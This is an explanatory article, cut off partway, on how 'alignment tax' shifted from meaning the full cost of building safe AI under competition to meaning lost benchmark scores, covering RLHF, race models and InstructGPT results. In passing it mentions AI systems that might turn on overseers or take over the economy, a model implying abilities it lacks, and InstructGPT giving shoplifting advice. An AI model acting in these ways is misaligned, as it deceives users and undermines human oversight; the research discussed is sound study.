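# "Alignment tax": how a term for the cost of safe AI came to mean lost benchmark scores

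## The two meanings, and the terms needed to follow them

In AI safety, "alignment" means getting an artificial intelligence system to do what people intend, and the "alignment tax" is what developers give up to achieve it. The older meaning of the term, here called the cost-of-safety sense, covers everything a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of the unaligned one a rival could build: money, staff time, computing power, performance and market position. A company that holds back a finished product for six months of safety tests while a competitor sells an untested one incurs this tax even if its own product turns out just as good. The later meaning, here called the benchmark sense, is narrower and covers only a fall in test scores. For example, a chatbot trained to be polite and turn down dangerous requests may afterwards translate French a little worse than before.

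Both meanings are in current use. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, uses the cost-of-safety sense. It defines the tax as the extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance of an aligned system relative to an unaligned one. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If alignment destroys all performance, the choice is between an unaligned system and none. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build human-level AI, also treats the tax as computing and time that slow a developer down. The idea also appears without the name, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026), which described an industry where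 many people think a slowdown may be necessary but no single company can risk slowing down alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

Machine-learning papers mostly use the term in the benchmark sense, though what that sense covers varies. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) applies the term to worse scores on reasoning tests and also discusses a loss of variety in what a model writes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead uses "safety tax", for an average drop of 2 to 4 percentage points on standard tests. LessWrong gives "safety tax" as another name for the wider cost, so readers can't tell from the wording alone which sense an author intends.

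### From text prediction to an assistant

The benchmark sense depends on how developers make a chat assistant. They start with a base model, also called a pretrained model, which is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text, much of it web pages, to predict what comes next. Given some text, the model continues it.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a further-trained version of the company's base model GPT-3, and showed how the two differ on the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3's continuation began "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and went on to ask for relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is useless as an answer but quite reasonable as a prediction, since a web page with one such line may well be a worksheet with several more. Jan Leike, then head of alignment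 research at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 treats the prompt as text on a random web page.

A base model can know a great deal and still be hard to use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large base model from Meta completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

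*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and the training set contained about 13,000 prompts. For the moon prompt, a contractor might write two plain sentences about astronauts. The model then continues learning to predict the next word, using the prompt and its answer as the text. According to Lambert, standard practice is to count only the model's predictions of the answer, so that it practices answering questions rather than writing more of them.

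SFT gives the model examples to copy. It does not tell the model which of two passable answers is better, and that is the job of the second step, the reward model. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces two answers to the moon prompt, one that starts with gravity and one about people who flew there and took pictures. A contractor prefers the pictures. From such comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, a second network learns to give any answer a single number, its reward. Only differences between rewards matter, and the usual formula turns a difference into a probability:

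P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the answer about pictures gets a reward of 2.0 and the answer about gravity gets 0.5, the gap of 1.5 means the reward model predicts that a contractor would choose the first about 82 times in 100. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made.

The third step is reinforcement learning against the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used another 31,000 prompts, this time with no human labels. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, optimizing too far for its score can make the model produce nonsense. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves further from the version that entered this step. After all three steps,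 InstructGPT's answer to the moon prompt began: "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consists of the reward model and the reinforcement learning, though many writers, including Lambert, also count SFT as part of it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

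Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction. In 2022, OpenAI said it took less than 2 percent of the computing and data used in the original training, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Post-training has since grown a great deal. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, uses about a million examples for SFT and about a million preference pairs, then adds a stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. This makes the alignment tax in the benchmark sense harder to measure than it was in 2022, because the gap between the base model's scores and the finished assistant's is no longer the effect of alignment alone. For example, a gain from the mathematics stage can hide a loss from the preference stage.

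### A score before and a score after

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking them. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions. In Lambert's example of this style, a right triangle has shorter sides of 3 and 4, and the model must pick the length of the longest side from four options. The moon prompt would make a poor benchmark question because it has many good answers, which is why OpenAI paid people to compare them. Multiple-choice scores leave out much of what these contractors were judging.

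Suppose a model answers 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly before a training step and 670 after it. Its score falls from 70% to 67%, so the tax is 3 percentage points. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax the same way, as the score before safety training minus the score after it, on a chosen set of general tests. A positive result is a benchmark regression, and a negative one means the model improved. Some papers subtract the other way round, so a loss has a minus sign.

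Whether 3 points is a real loss depends on the test. Assistants pick their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on two runs. Lambert reports measurements by the team behind Olmo 3, another open model, who ran a range of benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. The typical spread from run to run (the standard deviation) was 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The difference between two single runs is about 1.4 times as noisy as either run. A 3-point drop is therefore nearly ten times the expected noise on MMLU but only about one and a half times the noise on GPQA, where an unchanged model could produce it by chance.

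The scoring method can also distort the comparison. A base model may respond to a question by writing more questions, so testers often score it on the option to which it assigns the highest probability. They usually score an assistant on its written answer. According to Lambert, changing the prompt format can lower a score from 60 percent to nearly zero. If the scoring method changes between "before" and "after", the difference in scores reflects that change as well as the training.

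The measured tax also depends on the choice of tests. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports on a model before and after DPO training. Its score fell by 0.55 on an extraction task, too little to detect, by 3.52 on a task in JSON, a structured data format, and by 30.16 on a routing task. The average loss is 11.4, which is not close to the loss on any of the three tasks.

Even the sign can depend on the selection. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), safety training of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, had these effects:

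| Benchmark | Change in score |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.00 |
| WinoGrande | −1.50 |
| MMLU | −1.77 |
| HellaSwag | −2.25 |
| TruthfulQA | +9.14 |

The model gained an average of 0.7 points across all five benchmarks, but without TruthfulQA it lost an average of 1.4. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, which is close to what alignment training is supposed to fix. It seems odd to let a gain in truthfulness offset the losses from training a model to be truthful, but equally odd to leave that gain out if users care about it.

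### Aligned compared with what?

The figure of 70 in the toy calculation was the score of some particular system, and a different system would have given a different tax. The system with which the aligned model is compared is the baseline. There are three obvious candidates. One is the unaligned system that a rival has built or could build. Another is the same model before any fine-tuning, in other words the base model. The last is the same model after SFT but before RLHF. With invented scores, and the finished assistant at 67 throughout, they give three different taxes:

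| Baseline | Baseline's score | Aligned model's score | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's unaligned system | 74 | 67 | 7 |
| The same model before any fine-tuning | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| The same model after SFT | 68 | 67 | 1 |

All of these figures are correct. The 1 isolates the effect of RLHF on the score, and the 3 adds the effect of SFT. The 7 is closest to what worries a developer whose competitor neglects safety, but it is also the hardest to measure, because the competitor's system may be secret or may not exist yet. The base model is not an adequate substitute for that system. A company that cared nothing for safety would still want a product that answers the moon prompt, so it would do some fine-tuning of its own, and it could use the money it saved on safety to improve the model's mathematics.

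The meaning of "aligned" also varies. Ouyang and colleagues use it to mean helpful, honest and harmless in use, while Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, wants an AI that will not turn on its overseers even where it could succeed, as it might if it were more capable than they are. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that progress on one kind of alignment can set back another, because training that reduces a model's factual errors also makes it more competent, and therefore more dangerous if its aims are bad.

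## The first meaning: what safe AI costs when rivals build unsafe AI

The idea behind the alignment tax is older than the name. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which the EA Forum's wiki dates to 22 February 2017. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can handle most of the intellectual tasks people can. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote the page for Arbital, a website where readers could vote on whether they agreed with a claim, so he stated his claim exactly.

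Yudkowsky compares two projects with similar computing power and the same ideas about how to make AI capable. The responsible project hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Its rival takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposes that, in the ordinary case, the responsible project will need at least 50% more serial time than its rival, or two more years, whichever is less.

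Serial time is calendar time that a project can't shorten by hiring more people to work in parallel. If the careless project takes two years, the careful one must take at least three for the proposition to be true. If the careless project takes ten years, 50% more would be five years, so the two-year limit applies and the careful project must take at least twelve. These are minimum delays, and the standard of safety is modest, since a project with a 26% chance of success would meet it. Yudkowsky did not use the word "tax", and his proposition covers only time.

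Yudkowsky was answering people who agreed that a very intelligent system could have almost any goals, but who doubted that giving it good ones would take much longer. He argues mainly that strict demands for safety or reliability usually add at least 50% to development time in other kinds of engineering. A space probe needs extraordinary checking because nobody can repair it after launch. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons could work faster if their patients were large plants and 10% of them were allowed to die. Yudkowsky adds that people routinely underestimate how long projects take. He cites an old experiment in which students gave much the same estimates for the best case as for the average case, and the real results were usually slightly worse than their worst-case estimates.

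Apart from the NASA figure, these are guesses, and Yudkowsky presents them as what he believes to be normal. He points out that rockets would be far cheaper if explosions didn't matter, but a careless rocket company also loses its customers when its rockets explode. It therefore has to pay for most of the work of preventing explosions too, while the alignment tax is only the part of the cost that a careless rival can avoid. The analogy works better if an unaligned AI performs well for years and then fails once, catastrophically, because the careless project has a product to sell in the meantime.

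Yudkowsky also listed the extra work he expected an aligned project to do:

- It would let the AI improve only small parts of itself, and its programmers would do by hand what a careless project got from the AI's self-improvement.
- It would build a separate AI, with different training data, to inspect the main one.
- It would avoid huge neural networks wherever people needed to understand exactly what a component was doing.
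- It would keep its code off rented servers such as Amazon's.
- It would send major decisions through people, whose speed would then limit the whole system.
- Before each deployment, it would question the AI at length about what it expected to happen.

He thought the conclusion would hold even if the details were wrong, because anyone with a concrete plan for alignment would have some list of this kind. The AI industry has not followed his. OpenAI, for example, later trained its models on Microsoft's cloud. Either that precaution was unnecessary or OpenAI chose not to bear this part of the tax, and we can't tell which just from its renting the servers.

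### Christiano's demand for competitive alignment

Yudkowsky argued that the cost of safe AI would be large, but Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wanted researchers to aim for a method that made it negligible. In a blog post of 6 February 2017, sixteen days before the date of Yudkowsky's page, Christiano wrote that a good alignment method should be secure, meaning that it works even in the least convenient circumstances; scalable, meaning that it keeps working as AI becomes much more powerful; and competitive.

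He explained competitiveness by joking that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, because you can build a spreadsheet instead. The important question is how much you have to sacrifice. Ideally, developers could build safe AI that was as efficient and capable as the best AI they could build by any means, without needing much more data or computing or having to avoid particular techniques.

Christiano gave two reasons for setting the standard so high. First, researchers may too easily assume that the loss from a safety method will be tolerable. If the method forbids some useful technique, they can easily see that it is not fully competitive, but they can hardly tell whether a future system will lose 5% or 90% of its value. Second, nobody can use an uncompetitive method alone. If keeping control over an AI makes it less efficient, then by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts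 the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could forbid this, but Christiano considered such rules hard to enforce within one country and harder still between countries. He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for safety, and wanted researchers to keep that loss small because a larger one makes agreement harder.

His exact criterion allows for some cost. He would count a method as a success if the extra cost grew more slowly than the resources that go into the AI, so that alignment's share of the total fell towards zero as systems became more powerful. The cost includes both research and the extra computing needed to run the aligned system. With invented figures, where one method's cost is a fixed tenth of the budget and the other's is the square root of the budget:

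| Total budget | Fixed-share method: cost | Share | Square-root method: cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The two methods look identical at a budget of 100, but only the one with the falling share passes, even though its total cost still rises a hundredfold. A test of today's systems gives only one row of this table, so it can't show whether a method meets the criterion.

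Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected in a comment on the post that Christiano's requirements seemed very hard to meet and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano planned to aim for all of them and to relax one only after finding a fundamental obstacle. Shah doubted that researchers would recognize such an obstacle. They might spend years trying to prove a system robust, never succeeding and never learning that the goal was impossible, while the systems people built turned out robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Shah's example concerns security, but his objection also applies to the alignment tax. A method with a permanent tax of 5% fails Christiano's test, though governments might readily accept it. Christiano had said that the requirements might prove infeasible, in which case he wanted to know exactly why.

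### The 2019 talk

The earliest known use of "alignment tax" is in a talk Christiano gave on 29 August 2019 at EA Global in San Francisco, an effective altruism conference. According to Wiktionary, he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano said he might have to compromise if there was a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent or intelligent. The tax is the gap between the two, which he called the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment."

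Christiano called an AI aligned if it was trying to do what its operator wanted, even if it made mistakes. His slides, which he posted on LessWrong that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), divide the task of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects on society. Shah pointed out in a comment there that the tax appears only under alignment. If an AI misreads a scan because it lacks skill, the work of improving it is not part of the tax, because a rival who cared nothing for safety would want the same improvement.

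Christiano's wording in the talk also changed what the tax consists of. In 2017, Yudkowsky had measured it in months and Christiano in resources. In the 2019 sentence, the developer gives up competence or intelligence. A lower score on a test of ability fits that description quite well, though a year's delay doesn't obviously fit it. When researchers later applied the term to test scores, they took up one part of what Christiano had described.

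The talk, of which Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, published a written version the following April, offers two responses to the tax. One is to pay it. This means getting companies and governments to care enough to accept the cost, or helping them reach agreements under which all of them accept it. The other is to reduce it through research, and there are two ways of doing that:

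- Researchers can advance the kinds of AI that are easier to align. Christiano's example was a system that draws inferences from beliefs people can read, as opposed to an opaque network. He associated this view with MIRI. If the readable kind became as capable as the opaque kind, choosing it would cost nothing.
- They can take the kind of AI that companies already build and find a way to align it. Christiano spent most of his own time on this, and the training that produced InstructGPT is an attempt of this sort.

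Better coordination can make the tax easier to bear and also help society cope with AI's effects, which Christiano's slides treat as a separate task. Shah gave the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first declined to release in full. Because of concern about publishing it, researchers could develop ways to detect machine-written text and coordinate on when not to release a model.

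### The argument, and where it is weak

Put together, these writings make an argument with three premises:

1. Making AI safe costs time, money or performance.
2. A developer who ignores safety avoids that cost.
3. Competition rewards the developer who avoids it.

People who want safe AI must therefore either reduce the alignment tax until rivals gain very little by avoiding it, or get everyone who matters to bear it.

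Safety can be costly even when customers want it. One could argue that it adds no cost, since hardly anyone would buy a fast but unsafe self-driving car, and its maker has to work on safety to have a product at all. Some writers go further and argue that the tax is negative, which a later section takes up. But in an interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah explained that a company like Google deploys a single model that must meet perhaps 100 requirements at once. A change meant to improve safety disrupts some of the other requirements in ways nobody predicted, and even if the change itself is free, somebody has to find and repair the damage.

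In the same interview, Shah said there was no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up with catastrophically bad goals by default. This objection is about the benefit of the tax. If he is right, a careless developer may well build an acceptable system, and a careful one accepts the tax to guard against something that probably would not have happened. The protection may still be worthwhile, but it is harder to justify to a board of directors.

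It is also doubtful that careless developers avoid the alignment tax, since some of them suffer the consequences later. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* says caution can mean delay, expense and lower performance, and that YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wish they had accepted these before some of their AI systems embarrassed them. But the embarrassment comes afterwards. While a company is deciding how cautious to be, it worries more about a faster rival, or about spending money on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

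There may also be fewer careless developers than the argument suggests. A commenter on *Notes on Risk Compensation* doubted that anyone could tell the head of an AI lab from an outside safety researcher by how they weighed capability against safety, because safety researchers also tend to expect enormous benefits from advanced AI. This is a fair point about motives, but the argument holds if even one developer skips the precautions, and a developer who sincerely believes the danger is small will skip them without being reckless.

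### When carelessness wins

The third premise, that competition rewards whoever avoids the cost, depends on what kind of competition it is. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separated three things that alignment researchers had been calling by one name. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as early. He had searched an online forum for alignment research and found that people who wrote "competitive" usually meant performance, sometimes meant cost, and sometimes meant both. Date, the only thing in Yudkowsky's proposition, had mostly dropped out of the discussion. (Jan Leike later split the tax itself into three parts in a similar way.)

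Kokotajlo then sketched three futures to show why the difference matters. He did not claim that they were the likeliest ones.

| Future | What decides who controls it |
|---|---|
| One AI system improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage | Mostly the date |
| Billions of AI systems gradually take over the world economy over decades | Cost and performance |
| A few powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade | Mostly performance, because the best AI adviser wins |

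In the first future, a project that finishes 100 days late loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half as expensive. In the second, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but an aligned system that costs somewhat more to run could slowly lose its place in the economy.

The same alignment method can therefore put its users at little disadvantage in one future and a severe disadvantage in another. Kokotajlo guessed that training an advanced AI to have human values would take a long time to get right but would sacrifice little performance afterwards, which suits the gradual future. Designing an AI to avoid having large effects on the world would, he guessed, be cheap and fairly quick, but the AI would be useless for advising a government in the struggle between factions because its advice could not change much. These are only "hot takes", as he called them, but they make it hard to treat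 a method's alignment tax as a single number.

His larger worry was that in any competition between aligned and unaligned AI, some unaligned system will gain by cutting ethical corners that the aligned ones won't. He argued that this might not decide the outcome, because the gains may be small enough to matter only when competition is extremely intense, and a small advantage takes time to push everyone else out. Kokotajlo suggested hoping for a race somewhere between one where timing is all that matters, which leaves no time for alignment, and one with no deadline, which gives systems that cut corners decades to win.

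Even for someone who accepts all three premises, the conclusion has problems. LessWrong holds that with a tax of zero there would be no reason to deploy an unaligned system. *Alignment Is Not All You Need* disputes this sort of optimism, arguing that being first with advanced AI is so valuable that developers may rush and fail to apply a solution properly even when they have one. On the other hand, aligned AI may not need to match its rivals at everything. MIRI would settle for an aligned system with narrow capabilities, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. In his own comparison, Yudkowsky had already imagined a careful project building an AI for limited tasks while its rival built an unlimited one. If a limited system could do something that ended the race, its makers would only have to reach that point first. Most of the competitiveness Christiano describes would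 then be unnecessary, although timing would matter even more.

### A model of the race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turned the argument into mathematics. They credited the idea of a "safety tax" to Christiano and used it in the cost-of-safety sense. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's results follow two formulas:

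performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α × performance^−θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β set how quickly results improve with extra computing. "Safety" here means the odds that this developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means four chances in five of avoiding one. θ (theta) represents the tax. When θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves its odds of avoiding disaster unless the developer spends more on safety. When θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety, and when it is negative, better performance makes the system safer. The researchers suggest that θ may be low or negative where buyers think a system performs well only if it is safe, as with self-driving cars.

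A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. If one developer reaches a performance of 4 and its only rival reaches 6, the first has a 40% chance. The winner gets a prize of 1 if no disaster occurs, and the others get nothing. If a disaster does occur, nobody gets the prize and every developer incurs a penalty. In the basic version, any developer can cause the disaster, whether or not it wins.

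In this model, the careless developer suffers the penalty like everyone else. But it ignores the losses it causes its competitors, and every unit of computing it moves from safety to performance improves its own chance of winning the prize. The second premise should therefore say that the careless developer escapes only the part of the harm that falls on its competitors.

To see what θ does, suppose A and B are 1 and α and β are 0.5, so performance and safety both grow with the square root of spending. A developer first spends 16 units on each, and later 64 on each.

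| θ | Chance of avoiding a disaster, spending 16 + 16 | Spending 64 + 64 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 89% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 74% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |

The developer in the bottom row quadruples its spending on safety and still becomes more dangerous, because the performance it buys at the same time adds more risk than the safety spending removes. The dividing line is θ = α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues solved numerically for the spending that each of two identical developers would choose, given what the other did, and found the same line. More expensive computing makes a disaster less likely above the line, because developers cut back on performance more than on safety, and more likely below it. Restricting computing power could therefore help or harm, depending on a number that nobody has measured.

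They also examined what happens when a government or a cloud company gives developers different prices, as cloud companies already do. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes, because the subsidy in effect pays that developer's tax and lets it be safe and still win. When the tax (θ) is high, the subsidy does more good if it goes to the developer that is already ahead, because helping the weaker one catch up makes the race closer and leads both to cut corners. When the tax is low, the subsidy does more good if it goes to the weaker developer, since developers then have little reason to cut corners even in a close race.

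Developers in the model can disagree about how expensive safety is, and the more cautious developer is the one that thinks it is more expensive. Subsidizing that developer usually makes a disaster less likely if it is much more cautious than its rival, but often makes one more likely if it is only somewhat more cautious. A government following this advice would therefore need to know which developer was more cautious and by how much, and it could not rely on the labs' own accounts, since few would describe themselves as less careful than their competitors.

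These results depend on the model's formulas. There is good evidence that the performance of neural networks grows with computing power in roughly the way the model assumes, but much less evidence that their safety does. The researchers cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, that found this pattern on some safety benchmarks. The model also leaves out data and researchers' salaries, and assumes that no developer enters or leaves the race and that each knows exactly what the others believe. It is best used to check whether the verbal argument holds, and it does, but only for some values of θ.

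### A tax that changes as AI improves

The race model assumes that θ stays the same however capable AI becomes. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, dropped that assumption to settle a disagreement in how people talk about alignment. Some speak of "solving" it, as if the spending could stop one day, while others speak of a tax, as if the spending would go on forever.

Both patterns exist in other technologies. Engineers solved the problem of noise in communications with error-correcting codes, which add a little redundant data so that the receiver can repair mistakes, and they have reused that solution ever since. Computer security keeps needing new solutions because each new kind of software brings new ways to attack it. Most problems combine the two patterns. Error-correcting codes make every transmission slightly less efficient, and many individual security holes can be fixed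 permanently.

Cotton-Barratt's proposal is to measure capability and safety in the same unit, such as dollars or months of researchers' time, and to ask how much total safety spending is needed at each level of total capability spending. The safety tax is the ratio of the two. He drew curves without figures, so these are invented:

| Total spent on capability | Total safety spending needed | Safety tax |
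|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | 2% |

A developer who paid a 10% tax throughout would be safe in the second row but would be spending far too little on safety in the third. To get from the second row to the third safely, the developer would have to spend more on new safety work ($990 million) than on new capability work ($900 million). After that the problem is largely solved and the tax falls, so it would look small to anyone who measured it only at the beginning or the end.

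Cotton-Barratt expects the tax typically to peak partway through a technology's development. Weak technology needs little protection, and mature technology needs only known precautions. In between, developers need both precautions and the research to discover them. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether rivals can agree to accept the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles. Christiano's criterion concerns only the last of these. A method whose tax ends up near zero could satisfy it and still require a year in which most of the industry's new work was safety work.

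He judges that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond the best human abilities. A complication central to *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) is that AI will automate research and speed up technological progress, so earlier systems may change the conditions under which people have to make later ones safe. An AI that is good at safety research could lower the peak, and one that is better at capability research could bring it forward.

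He also lists several ways in which the picture is too simple. Safety is a matter of degree, so each level of risk people will accept has its own curve, and for AI those curves may lie far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Capability and safety each have many parts that a single sum of money can't represent. Some safety work may also be impossible to begin until a certain level of capability exists, or may take people time to think through. In that case a developer with enough money to reach the peak could still be late, so the serial time that Yudkowsky counted in 2017 would matter here too.

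## How papers of 2021 and 2022 turned the cost into a test score

In 2019 Christiano could describe the alignment tax but not measure it, because he was comparing an aligned AI with the best unaligned one that anybody could build, and both were hypothetical. With large language models, researchers could take one model, try to make it behave better, and run the same tests on both versions. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind made such comparisons with some of the largest models of the time, and "alignment tax" became a name for the difference in scores.

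### A prompt instead of training

The earliest of these papers, from December 2021, came from Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees had started that year. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They shared other researchers' concern that extremely capable AI might be a different kind of problem, but thought the best approach was to align existing models. They considered but left out a fourth requirement, that an AI should accept correction and carry out instructions as people meant them. They also said they had not chosen their criteria with security in mind, so people would need other protections against an AI that was not fully aligned.

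The researchers used a very mild method to align a model. Before the group had any tests to tune against, two of them wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The group put this prompt in front of whatever the user typed. A model that continues the text in the same style will behave like the assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the larger models did better on questions about harm when they had the prompt.

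Askell and colleagues compared each model with the prompt to the same model without it, using seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave versions of the models with extra Python training two coding tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, in which a model writes short Python functions from a description. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word from a long passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by about as much for large models as for small ones. They concluded that large models incur little alignment tax.

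The coding result is less clear than it looks because the comparison changed two things at once. Besides the prompt of 14 polite conversations, the prompted models received each problem as a request from a person, followed by the start of a reply in which the assistant claimed to have tested the function and to know it was correct. That claim alone might well lead a model that imitates web text to write better code. On Lambada, the layout of the passages, such as their spacing and punctuation, changed the scores by much more than the prompt did, so a small loss on such a test is weak evidence that the prompt did harm.

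The prompt also had a drawback that none of these scores measured. The models could read only 8,192 tokens at once (a token is a word or part of one), and when the researchers prepared training text with the prompt in front, they had room for only about 1,500 tokens after it. They listed the lost space, extra computing and extra memory as disadvantages of prompting. If "alignment tax" means the cost of safety, these losses are part of it, since a rival who left out the prompt could offer a model that read much longer documents and cost less to run. But the paper's section on alignment taxes covers only the tests.

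Askell and colleagues largely removed this cost with a method they called context distillation. They fine-tuned the model until its predictions without the prompt resembled its earlier predictions with it. The distilled model behaved much like the prompted one, although contractors who compared the two preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

They warned that a small tax from a prompt did not mean stronger interventions would carry no tax. They doubted that prompting could ever produce full alignment, because it might only teach a model to imitate an honest assistant. Such a model might, for instance, imply that it can book a flight when it can't. They also worried that people might treat progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness.

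Their explanation of the term matters more for its history than the scores do. They described a general concern that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance, so that aligned models might be "weaker than raw or unaligned models", and cited nobody for the idea. Christiano had compared an aligned system with a rival's unaligned one. By writing "raw or unaligned", they replaced the rival's system with the base model, as if the two were much the same. This made the tax easy to measure, because every developer has its own base model.

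### InstructGPT's lower scores

In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published their paper on InstructGPT. They took the words "helpful, honest and harmless" from Askell's group, but when these aims conflicted during training, they prioritized helping the user. In their final evaluations, they told contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead, which they said was what they really cared about. When somebody asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, its answer was to target quiet parts of the shop and wrap food in foil. Any loss of test scores therefore came largely from making the model follow instructions, and only partly from making it safe.

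The losses, measured against GPT-3 at the same size, were clearest on four tests. SQuADv2 consists of questions about a paragraph, some of which the paragraph doesn't answer. DROP has questions that may need counting or arithmetic, such as which age group in a city had the second most people. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a short description. The fourth test is translation from French to English, scored by how closely the result matches a human translation. The table gives results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, on a scale of 0 to 100. Testers presented each question either alone or after a few solved examples.

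| Test | Solved examples? | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | All |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | All |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | All |
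| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 69% |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |

With no examples in the prompt, ordinary RLHF lowered the model's score by about a third on SQuADv2, more than a third in translation and half on DROP. But the model's score without examples rose from 56.3 to 70.4 on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another. The model also became slightly better at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

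Ouyang and colleagues also doubted that tests like these reflected how customers used their models. Classifying text and answering questions made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. On customers' own prompts, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. A company would have had little reason to keep using GPT-3 to draft advertisements, though it might have had reason to keep using it to translate French.

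### Mixing the old text back in

To recover the lost scores, OpenAI changed what the model was trying to maximize during reinforcement learning. The new version had three terms:

objective = average of [reward − β × log(P_new / P_SFT)] + γ × average of [log P_pretraining]

The reward is the reward model's score for an answer. P_new is the model's current probability of giving that answer, and P_SFT is the fine-tuned model's probability of giving it before reinforcement learning began. Their ratio measures how far the model has moved, and β, which OpenAI set at 0.02, controls the size of the penalty for that movement. Suppose an answer has a reward of 1.5 and has become 100 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.02 × 4.6, or about 0.09, which reduces the answer's score to 1.41.

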